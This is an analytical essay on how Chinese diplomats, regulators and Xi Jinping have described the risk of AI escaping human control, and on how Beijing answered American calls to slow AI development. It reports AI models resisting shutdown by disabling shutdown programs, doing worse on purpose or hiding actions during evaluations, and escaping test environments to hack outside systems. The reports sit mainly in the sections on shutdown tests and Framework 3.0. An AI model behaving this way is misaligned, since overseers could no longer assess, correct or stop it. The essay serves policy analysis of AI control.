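Zhang Hanhui's lamp illustrates a different danger, that the wrong person will give the orders. The genie in the story obeys whoever holds the lamp, even a wicked sorcerer who steals it. Loss of control is almost the opposite problem, because then the AI would follow nobody's orders. The lamp fits Zhang's subject, since he went on to say that AI should not become "a tool of individual countries that seek military domination".

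Xie didn't soften the comparison with a treasure cave or a lamp. He also said that AI itself could open the box, whereas Ding said AI might become one without good rules. Taken literally, Xie's version is the darkest of the three. But he proposed the same remedy as Ding, and he probably didn't mean to make a separate claim about the technology.

### The wild horse and the stop button

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, came much closer to describing loss of control in an earlier speech that did not mention Pandora's box. He addressed the Security Council in July 2023, at the same meeting where Zeng Yi warned that AI could cause human extinction, but unlike Zeng, he spoke for the government. In the passages that MIRI quotes, Zhang said countries must regulate AI to stop it from "turning into a runaway wild horse", ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and keep machines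 from killing autonomously. He also wanted people to test AI systems throughout their life cycle and to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

The horse is a fairly mild image, because a rider whose horse bolts wants better reins, and still wants the horse. The stop button is more demanding. It protects people only if all of the following are true:

- Somebody notices the danger in time.
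- That person has the authority to stop the system, and is willing to use it.
- The system doesn't resist, and no copy of it is still running somewhere else.

Zeng later told Senator Sanders that people might not know when to step in, which would defeat the first condition. The third condition already looks doubtful, because when Zeng's colleagues tested whether models obey an order to stop, GPT-5.2 failed every time. If governments took the button seriously, they would have to forbid any system people couldn't reliably switch off. For superintelligence, that would come close to a conditional ban, though Zhang didn't draw this conclusion.

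Zhang seems to have wanted China both to regulate AI and to develop it faster. Xinhua's *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023) reports that he called AI a "double edged sword" in the same speech and wanted countries to work out guiding principles through dialogue. In March 2024 he told a panel of diplomats in Beijing that China should promote regulation and invest more in "forward-looking" AI research. Zhao Ziwen's *China's UN envoy calls for 'forward-looking' AI research and regulation*, in the *South China Morning Post*, adds that he used the United States as a cautionary tale, because companies there control many aspects of the technology that he thought governments should control. He presumably also wanted government officials to decide when to press the stop button.

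### A warning about American AI

Zhang Hanhui made the most alarming claim of any of these diplomats in April 2025, four months before his remark about the lamp. He said that the United States had left AI unchecked to maintain its dominance, that American companies were driven by profit, and that uncontrolled development "can turn into a disaster for human civilization". TASS's headline, *Uncontrolled AI growth in US could doom humanity*, is a little stronger than his own words.

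His evidence was much smaller in scale. He cited cases of American chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, which he called the first attack planned using ChatGPT. These are serious harms, and better regulation might prevent some of them, but neither is evidence about whether AI could end civilisation. The Las Vegas case involved a person misusing an AI system rather than AI escaping human control.

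Zhang then contrasted this record with China's, listing Chinese safety requirements and a governance framework from 2024. He asked nothing of the United States, and his readers in Russia could do little about American companies, so the interview makes most sense as an argument that China is the more responsible power. It would also be a good example of the "threat narratives" that a spokesperson for Zhang's own ministry complained about in September 2026. The spokesperson said such narratives disrupt global AI governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

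### Xie Feng on brakes and iron curtains

In 2026 Xie mostly used images of roads and borders when he talked about AI. He used "iron curtain", Winston Churchill's name for the division of Europe after the Second World War, to describe keeping the American and Chinese AI industries apart. In April, at an international business forum in Philadelphia, he called for clearly defined limits to national security so that trade and technological cooperation could return to "common sense and rationality", CGTN reported.

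*Newsweek* asked Xie in May whether he expected cooperation, competition or confrontation over AI (O'Connor, 2026, *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and 'Chinamaxxing'*). He said AI had brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and that he had discussed it with Henry Kissinger at all seven of their meetings since 2023. He accepted that the two countries would compete, but wanted them to "check brakes before setting off".

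That phrase is the closest Xie came to the reasoning behind a conditional ban. Applied to AI, it would mean that a laboratory shouldn't build a system until it knows how to stop it, just as a driver shouldn't start a car until the brakes work. But Xie clearly thought AI development was already under way. In the same answer he praised DeepSeek's latest model and said that AI would "empower industries across the board" under China's new five-year plan. He also said that development and security deserved equal emphasis, which leaves open what should happen when they conflict.

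A month later, at a US-China Business Council dinner, he added that AI must not "grow wild". According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he also opposed a rush to fence off territory, a new iron curtain and an "AI version of Star Wars". Only the warning about wild growth clearly calls for restraint by AI developers, and it would apply to Chinese companies as much as American ones. His other warnings are about how China and the United States treat each other. Xie asked the executives to help break down barriers between the two countries' technologies, markets and industries, which would probably speed up AI development.

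In September *Newsweek* asked Xie whether a new arms race or space race was coming, and whether it would make AI a greater threat to humanity's existence, according to UDN's *喊話中美應為AI安護欄 陸駐美大使：非搞競賽、拉鐵幕*, a Taiwanese report based on the embassy's Chinese text. Xie replied that the two countries had a special responsibility to install guardrails and brakes, and not to race or draw an iron curtain. He cited Xi Jinping's view that AI must always remain under human control. In the reported parts of his answer, he neither accepted nor rejected the idea that AI threatens human existence.

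A guardrail lets a driver go fast with less risk of leaving the road, while a brake slows the car down. Xie wanted both, but he was talking about installing brakes, not using them. He didn't say what the brakes would consist of, who would decide to apply them, or whether Chinese models would have them.

He was more specific about openness. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), a *Washington Examiner* article, quotes him as saying "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation are the real recipe for risk". He pointed out that a Chinese open model had helped after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and concluded that "open source and openness do not create insecurity". One incident can't establish that, and it doesn't address Bengio's objection that bad actors could misuse open models.

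Xie ended by hoping that AI would bring "the dawn of a new era" instead of "the dusk of humanity". This was a standard diplomatic contrast between a good future and a bad one, much like Ding's box and cave. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, reporting the remark, said in its headline that China and the United States should cooperate on AI to keep humanity from declining. Someone who saw only the headline would think that Xie had warned about human survival.

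### Three tests of what the remarks signal

A diplomat's warning reveals more if the speaker names superintelligence, goes beyond Beijing's standing position, or commits China to something. The table lists the main remarks.

| Speaker and date | What could go wrong | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | AI escapes human control or kills autonomously | Risk warnings, testing and a way to stop AI |
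| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Countries compete recklessly | Robust rules made through the UN |
| Xie Feng, February 2025 | AI opens "Pandora's box", and competition goes unchecked | AI for good and better global governance |
| Zhang Hanhui, April 2025 | American companies put profit before safety | AI under control, as he says it is in China |
| Zhang Hanhui, August 2025 | Countries use AI to seek military domination | Joint efforts to prevent militarisation |
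| Xie Feng, September 2026 | The two powers race and cut themselves off from each other | Joint guardrails and brakes, and more openness |

None of these remarks mentions superintelligence. Zhang Jun's reference to risks beyond human control could include it, but could equally include a weapon that selects the wrong target. The other five are mainly about how governments and companies behave, and would make sense even if AI never became much more capable.

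Xie's recent remarks don't go beyond the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping, either. They express both parts of it in more colourful language. According to MIRI, Xi called in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control", including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That is more explicit than anything in Xie's interviews. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi also used his speech to object to the "overstretching" of national security, a complaint that usually accompanies Xie's images.

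Zhang Jun has the strongest claim of these diplomats to have gone further than his government, but his speech is better evidence that the idea of human control was acceptable in Beijing by mid-2023. Although he spoke three months before Xi introduced his Global AI Governance Initiative, and a stop button is more concrete than the initiative's general principle of human control, the science ministry had already included that principle in its 2021 norms.

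The remarks also commit China to very little. *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classifies Zhang Jun's speech as an unenacted proposal by China's central government. Ding came closest to a promise, according to Geopolitechs, when he said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". But he didn't say what would count as unrestrained, and DeepSeek had intensified the competition only the day before by releasing its R1 model. By September 2026 Xie could point to an agreement with Washington on further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but these don't limit what anyone builds.

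### Do the diplomats want limits, or access?

MIRI is hopeful, and lists Ding's and Zhang Jun's speeches among the evidence that China wants to coordinate with other countries on AI. Chinese officials have consistently asked for common rules since at least 2023, at the Security Council, at Davos and in interviews for American readers, which supports this view. Ding's comparison with nuclear and biological security also suggests that he thought AI dangerous enough to need more than voluntary promises. And Chinese diplomats have said so often that AI must stay under human control that they would find it awkward to reject an American proposal by denying that humans could lose control of AI.

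However, MIRI's selection makes the message sound simpler than it was. It quotes Xi's warning about loss of control but not his complaint about national security, and it doesn't mention Xie's speeches, where such warnings and complaints are hardest to separate.

A sceptic would say that the diplomats talk about danger because it gives China a reason to demand a larger part in making the rules. Xie's complaints about a "blockade", "enclosure" and "iron curtain" all refer to barriers between the two countries' technology industries, and China would gain from removing them whether or not AI is dangerous. Dong Ting, the Tsinghua scholar who thinks American warnings direct attention to Silicon Valley, applies the same analysis to China. In the article that CISS republished, Dong describes China's slogan that AI safety is "a global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

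The institutions that Chinese officials favour give the sceptic some support. Ding wanted the UN at the centre. Shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xie invited the United States to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among its members. The United States would be joining a body that its main rival initiated and hosts, so China could invite it with little risk, knowing that Washington would probably refuse.

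Senator Ted Cruz has raised concerns that China is secretly trying to turn Americans against AI so that it can win the race, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s report on Xie's September interview. Xie's public remarks are poor evidence for this, because they were largely favorable to AI. He told Americans that it could bring a new era, defended models that anyone can download, and asked American companies to work more closely with Chinese ones.

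The hopeful and sceptical readings can both be partly right, because a government can fear an AI disaster and also want advanced chips. But the remarks are much better evidence that Beijing wants a say in the rules than that it would accept limits on its own laboratories. A diplomat who wanted to explore such limits could offer to hold back China's most advanced models if the United States did the same. Xie had a good opportunity to do so when *Newsweek* asked him about threats to human existence, but in the reports of his answer he praises China's models and makes no such offer.

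## Does official policy treat loss of control as a danger, and does it ban anything?

Chinese policy documents treat loss of control as a danger and have described it in growing detail since 2023. They forbid very little because of it. Binding rules restrict some AI products, and Xi Jinping has agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but no known Chinese law or policy prohibits building superintelligence.

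### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2025

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, highlights another line of the Initiative, which asks for steady improvement in the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. A government that applied the first line literally would have to reject any system that might escape human control, while a company can satisfy the second by making each model somewhat easier to control than the last. Later documents repeat the call for constant human control but mostly recommend gradual improvements.

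TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to put the Initiative into practice, according to SESEC. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a news report from September 2026, describes it as the first Chinese framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The framework says nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control.

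The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented to other countries in July 2025, was much blander. It asked governments to assess risks, test AI systems and share information about threats and emergencies, but it contained no comparable scenario.

Two months later, TC260 made the scenario more specific in version 2.0 of its framework. According to CNA, the new text said that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources and sought power. Such a leap would be a particular problem for the approach Xue Lan described to Senator Sanders, which was to correct imperfect rules later, because regulators might get no warning.

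Version 2.0 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose". The regulator published the commentary, which suggests that it found the idea acceptable. But the commentary has less authority than the framework, which isn't law itself.

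### What Xi said in July 2026

When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he went further than in his earlier public remarks. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. He had given a similar warning at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. The public sees only summaries of those sessions, whereas in Shanghai he was addressing both China and the rest of the world.

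Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China adds that he also called for new AI laws and regulations. The measures make most sense as a chain:

1. Laws make somebody responsible for watching an AI system and give somebody the power to stop it.
2. Monitoring detects unusual behaviour, such as an AI agent using a password that nobody gave it.
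3. An early warning reaches regulators and other companies that use the same system.
4. An emergency team disconnects the system, looks for copies and repairs the damage.

Chinese officials already think about other disasters in this way. Sheehan notes that the Third Plenum's 2024 decision called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" of biological dangers shortly before its clause on AI. The approach works well for an epidemic, which usually begins with a few cases, and it would also work for an AI agent that misbehaves in one company's network. It is much weaker against the sudden leap that Framework 2.0 describes, because an AI that could outwit its operators might hide the warning signs. The approach also does nothing to prevent a laboratory from building such an AI.

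Xiaomeng Lu of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the prominence of the passage matters as much as its content. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or include it in a list of other concerns. In her account, they saw the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are close to the best, she thinks leaders take it more seriously. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

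Most of what is known about the speech concerns other subjects. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, summarised it at a meeting in Xi'an five weeks later under four themes: development, security, civilisation and governance. According to his *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), Xi called AI a "new engine of world economic growth". Sun repeated that AI must always be under human control but didn't use the words "loss of control". On security, he focused on people misusing AI. He said some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and he wanted countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use".

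### What are "inherent and secondary risks"?

Both Sun and the specialists in DigiChina's collection single out a phrase from the speech, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). It sounds vague in English, but the terms have a technical meaning in TC260's frameworks, which sort AI risks into three groups:

- **Inherent risks** (*neisheng*, 内生) come from faults in the technology itself, such as a model that invents facts or training data that somebody has tampered with.
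- **Application risks** arise when people use AI wrongly or when an AI system fails in use.
- **Secondary risks** (*yansheng*, 衍生) are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also puts AI that escapes human control in this group.

If Xi was using TC260's terms, "secondary risks" include AI escaping human control, as well as much less dramatic problems such as unemployment. But ministries don't use the terms consistently. According to *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary on the site Mondaq, the government's May 2026 policy on AI agents lists inherent risks, supply-chain risks and "secondary risks of application". In that policy, "secondary" refers to harm from using AI. Even TC260's English edition translates *yansheng* as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

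Arcesati suggests that the other half of the phrase, "inherent" risks, might show that Xi is concerned about design flaws in models, and so about AI that behaves unpredictably. However, she doesn't think his speech or other signals from Beijing clearly show concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. "Controllable" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

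She also points to an essay that the party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that human control includes preserving people's judgement and power in a world full of AI, which is broader than being able to switch a machine off.

A Korean writer gives a more political interpretation in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026). He argues that the United States sees the danger as technology that escapes from humans, while China sees it as technology that escapes the order of the state and society. He notes that the latest framework lists threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity alongside the disasters Americans worry about.

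The choice between these meanings affects which systems would count as out of control:

| Meaning of control | A system that would fail |
|---|---|
| People can correct or stop the AI | A model that disables its off switch |
| People keep their own judgement | An obedient adviser that officials trust so completely that they stop thinking |
| The state keeps political order | A chatbot that does what its user asks and writes forbidden political texts |
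| China doesn't depend on foreigners | A reliable American model that its maker could withdraw |

The Chinese government probably has all four concerns. Only the first is close to what Zeng Yi and other scientists mean when they warn about superintelligence, though the second resembles Zeng's fear that people will hand over their decisions. Xi's phrase doesn't show which concern he would prioritize if they conflicted.

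### How Framework 3.0 describes loss of control

The regulators' experts at TC260 gave a more concrete answer two months later in version 3.0 of the framework, released on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped draft the framework, along with research institutes and companies.

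TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) again classes AI escaping human control as a secondary risk, but it also lists behaviour that could lead to loss of control under its other two headings. The inherent risks include models that break rules to finish a task, obtain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. The application risks include an agent that decides on its own to attack a computer network while pursuing a legitimate goal.

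A box in the text describes three kinds of incident, which the drafters take from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown program so that they could continue.
- Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into real outside systems to improve their scores.

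The last description closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, though the box names no company. None of the three requires the self-awareness that TC260 imagined in 2024. The drafters have moved from speculating about a future mind to describing behaviour that developers have already reported in existing models. This makes the danger easier for engineers to test for and harder for sceptical officials to dismiss as science fiction.

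The incidents also threaten both requirements in a common Chinese definition of control. The Tsinghua CISS glossary cites a 2024 work on command and control technology, which says that control requires a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct its course. People cannot accurately assess a model that hides its abilities, or correct one that disables its off switch. TC260 similarly warns that such behaviour challenges people's ability to operate and interrupt AI and to trust safety tests.

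The TC260 document comes closest to the usual argument about superintelligence in its preface. The preface says AI has already shown signs of models that learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively, at an accelerating pace, and that whether this will outrun human foresight and control requires "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted a red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval, while the preface asks people only to watch the process.

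The framework's principles also call for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development", and for active research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks". This implies that those shared norms don't exist yet.

### What the framework recommends, and whether it binds anyone

Under the principle about preventing loss of control, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. This is almost exactly what Xi had asked for in July. Most of the detailed advice concerns AI agents. As OhmyNews describes it, an organisation should:

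1. give each agent its own identity, so that people can trace what it does
2. give it only the permissions it needs for its task
3. require a human to approve high-risk operations
4. cancel its credentials and remove any leftover processes when it retires the agent.

The commentary compares this to managing an employee from recruitment to departure. Suppose a company uses an agent to book business trips. The agent could look up flights but not salaries, and a person would have to approve expensive purchases. If a malicious website tricked it, the agent could do only limited damage.

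These are sensible precautions against ordinary failures, but they assume that the model stays within its permissions. A model that finds flaws in its environment and breaks out, like those described in TC260's box, might give itself permissions that its owner had refused. Human approval has a weakness too, because people may not know when to step in, as Zeng pointed out to Sanders.

TC260 also wants organisations to grade risks by where an AI system is used, how widely, and how intelligent it is, and to match precautions to the grade. OhmyNews reports five grades. The intelligence criterion is important because a later version could use it to set stricter conditions for the most capable models, whatever their purpose.

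Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that testing would have three layers: a company's evaluation of its own system, verification by a third party, and further checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's technical centre, said in the same report that China still urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

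The framework is voluntary. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV, the interviewer described it as guidance, not mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed but said that regulators could use it to assess companies and that customers might trust a company more if it complied. The Foreign Ministry also presented the measures as recommendations, according to Rediff.

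Wen's ruler gives companies a practical reason to comply, particularly in China, where they depend on the regulator's goodwill, but it gives regulators no clear legal basis for punishing a company that ignores the advice.

Parts of the framework may become binding later. OhmyNews describes a hierarchy in which national standards turn the framework's ideas into requirements, and industry rules then make them more specific. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to CNA. Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI, said the standard would be the world's first of its kind. Depending on its wording, it could force companies to prevent some of the behaviour in TC260's box.

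### What China does prohibit or restrict

China's binding AI rules mostly concern products that reach the public. The table includes the main non-binding texts for comparison.

| Measure | What it restricts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, 2022 | Services that spread harmful or politically sensitive content | Binding |
| Rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Chatbots and similar services for the public | Binding |
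| Statement by Xi and Biden, November 2024 | AI control over the use of nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Agents that deprive users of the final decision | Policy document |
| Rules on human-like AI services, 2026 | Certain services for children | Binding |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nothing outright | Voluntary |

The earliest of these rules already required "safety/security evaluations". Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or violated citizens' rights, although the term could also describe the testing that AI safety researchers ask for. A model could pass the evaluations and still be dangerous in ways unrelated to the content it produced.

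The nearest thing to an official delay came in 2023, with the rules on generative AI. CNA reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished the rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August. This shows that the government can make the whole industry wait. However, the companies had already built these products, and the end of the wait did not depend on scientists agreeing that they were safe.

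The same rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a far more capable model and use it internally, for example to speed up its own research, without passing the checks for a public service. If such a model escaped during testing, it would do so before the rules on public release applied.

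Xi and President Joe Biden accepted a clearer limit in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most important restriction on AI that Xi has personally endorsed, and it forbids a specific use however capable the system is. But it isn't a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It also doesn't rule out using AI to detect missiles and advise commanders. A president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow the AI's advice, which would leave humans with only formal control over the decision.

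The May 2026 policy on agents comes closest to a domestic rule about loss of control. In it, the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry identified "operational loss of control" as a risk. They wanted developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. They also wanted users to know about an agent's decisions and keep the final say. CNA calls these "rules" that "require" developers to act, but the legal commentary on Mondaq classifies the text as a policy document. If an agent causes damage, any liability for the company would come mainly from existing law, such as contract, data protection and cybersecurity law.

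### Does any document forbid, delay or name superintelligence?

None of these measures forbids or delays superintelligence. CNA notes that China's approach differs from Western calls to pause work on the most capable models until better safeguards exist. Officials rely instead on duties for developers, technical standards, security assessments and outside testing. These can make a system safer, but they don't limit how capable it may be.

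Official texts rarely use the word "superintelligence". It doesn't appear in the headings or principles of Framework 3.0, and the preface mentions recursive improvement without naming what might result. Chinese leaders have been more willing to mention AGI, which they describe as something to develop. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) and preventing its risks. The term is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include today's chatbots.

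Officials appear to have considered superintelligence even though they don't use the word. TC260's scenarios include a system that makes a leap in intelligence, acquires power and competes with humanity for control, which would be a superintelligence under most definitions. But the scenarios describe how a system might behave after things have gone wrong. They weren't written to define what companies may not build, which a ban would need to do.

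### The policies that push development

The government is much more specific about what it wants companies to build. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to spread AI throughout the economy and society. Sun says China wants a fully "smart economy and smart society" by 2035.

*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on industrial practice by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes development as a flywheel in which innovation leads to new applications and those applications encourage more innovation. Safety is a "core" that companies should build into the flywheel. In this picture, safety helps development run smoothly and gives nobody a reason to stop it.

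Open-source models are part of the same strategy. Schaefer notes that Xi renewed China's commitment to them in July, although the most advanced models are becoming more expensive to train and riskier to release. She thinks the popularity of open-source models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

The new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization gives this strategy an institution. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls it an authoritative and open platform, and wants countries to coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards. Sun lists it among the "international public goods" that China provides, next to programmes that help poorer countries develop their AI. He doesn't suggest it should inspect laboratories or limit what they train.

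Schaefer sees the organisation as a competitor to Western-led bodies and a way to spread Chinese AI in developing countries. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations, but wants to see a broader range of members before she calls it a success. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the promise of access will appeal to countries without leading AI companies, even if they doubt that Beijing would put equality before its own political preferences.

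China also released three documents on cooperation at the Shanghai conference, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). One covers joint development, one covers the international governance of AI ethics, and one covers common standards that would let AI agents from different countries trust each other and work together.

### Where development and security conflict

Officials reconcile these policies with the phrase "equal emphasis on development and security". Sun compares the two to the wings of a bird, and says there will be no development without security. Chinese policy advisers also like to quote an older party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

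The slogan works well when one measure serves both development and safety. A factory will buy more robots if they don't injure its workers, and a bank will use an agent more readily if it can trace every payment. But the slogan gives no guidance when a laboratory could build a much more capable model and nobody can show that it would be safe. Framework 3.0 doesn't resolve this conflict. It calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and in the same sentence makes the prevention of risks the starting point and ultimate purpose.

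Official aims conflict most clearly over open models. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer can't repair every copy. The emergency response that Xi asked for would therefore be least effective against open models, which he promotes. TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders can't easily check them. The danger of losing control extends to Chinese models as well as American ones. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, CNA reports.

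Arcesati mentions media reports that China could start restricting foreign access to its open models, but she says it is unclear whether officials fear that the models are unsafe or that valuable technology is leaking out. Restrictions alone would not show which concern was behind them.

Regulatory "sandboxes" have a similar problem. These are programmes in which companies try out new products under supervision with some relief from the usual rules, not the isolated computer environments that engineers also call sandboxes. TC260 recommends the programmes because they leave room for mistakes and corrections. That is reasonable for a delivery robot or a medical chatbot, but not for a system that makes the sudden leap described in Framework 2.0.

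The speed of adoption also causes difficulties, because AI Plus encourages organisations to adopt agents now, while officials say that some of the necessary tests are still missing. Common standards would help agents cooperate across borders, but could also help an error spread. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a contaminated medical database that leads one agent to change patients' treatment and another to pass the changes on.

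Chinese officials regard access to technology as part of security. TC260's framework lists export controls by "individual countries" among the inherent risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. But limits on advanced chips and large data centres are also among the most practical ways to enforce a ban on superintelligence, since training the most capable models requires so many of them. TC260 objects to limits that one country imposes on others, which leaves room for limits that China and the United States agree on. Chinese negotiators would still have to be convinced that such an agreement wasn't a disguised attempt to contain China.

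## Why did Beijing reject American calls to slow down?

Chinese officials objected to the American calls of September 2026 mainly because the most prominent one came with a demand to keep advanced chips out of China. State media called this containment, Beijing's usual word for efforts to hold back China's development. The Foreign Ministry didn't say slowing down would be wrong in itself. About two weeks later, Xi Jinping and President Trump agreed on more talks about AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither limits what a company may build.

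### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. He thought that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months if researchers didn't slow down. Elon Musk agreed the same day, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

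He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. With remote access, a company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet.

The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* quotes his main reasons. A Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and yet a global slowdown would need the cooperation of China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". His reasoning seems to be roughly this:

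1. If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones don't, China could take the lead.
2. An autocratic government with the most powerful AI would endanger other countries.
3. Chip controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to catch up, so American ones can slow down with less risk of losing their lead.
4. American caution alone can't protect the world for long, because a Chinese company could eventually build the same dangerous systems. China therefore has to join in.

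The third and fourth steps are hard to combine, since one weakens China and the other needs its consent. Taking Beijing's point of view, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to computing power. Washington could offer to lift the controls in exchange for cooperation, as Amodei's supporters might argue, but Amodei wanted to keep them so that the United States would stay ahead.

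He did not speak for the American government either. On 14 September Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said the next day that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Beijing was therefore responding to proposals by company heads, not to an official American offer to slow down.

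The essay also came at a bad time. Days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. The agencies said Anthropic's Claude was among the models copied. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

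### The Foreign Ministry's two answers

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered questions about the American warnings on two consecutive days. News reports often quote only one of his answers, which makes Beijing look either more dismissive or more worried than it was.

On Monday 14 September, a reporter asked Guo about the calls to slow AI down and about Amodei's claim that China's AI threatens American national security, according to Global Times. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and would serve nobody's interest. Global Times's translation has "spreading threat narratives" instead of "fearmongering". His complaint fits Amodei's claim much better than the calls to slow down. He was probably accusing Amodei of exaggerating the danger from China, and he didn't say whether AI was developing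 too fast.

On Tuesday Guo was asked about the dangers of AI itself. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, had warned that people developing advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Guo noted the remarks "by some in the US AI industry" and didn't call them fearmongering. He said the "incredible speed" of AI development made it all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", Rediff reported. He also said "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" and that the United Nations should play the main role.

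The two answers are consistent. Guo started from a position close to Amodei's, accepting that AI could escape control and that the speed of its development was a reason to act. But he asked for safeguards and global rules instead of the slower pace Amodei wanted, and he rejected the idea that China was part of the danger. Both answers gave the government's official position, but neither committed Chinese companies to anything.

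### How a slowdown could become containment

State media made the accusation that Guo only hinted at. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Its later articles filled in the rest of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

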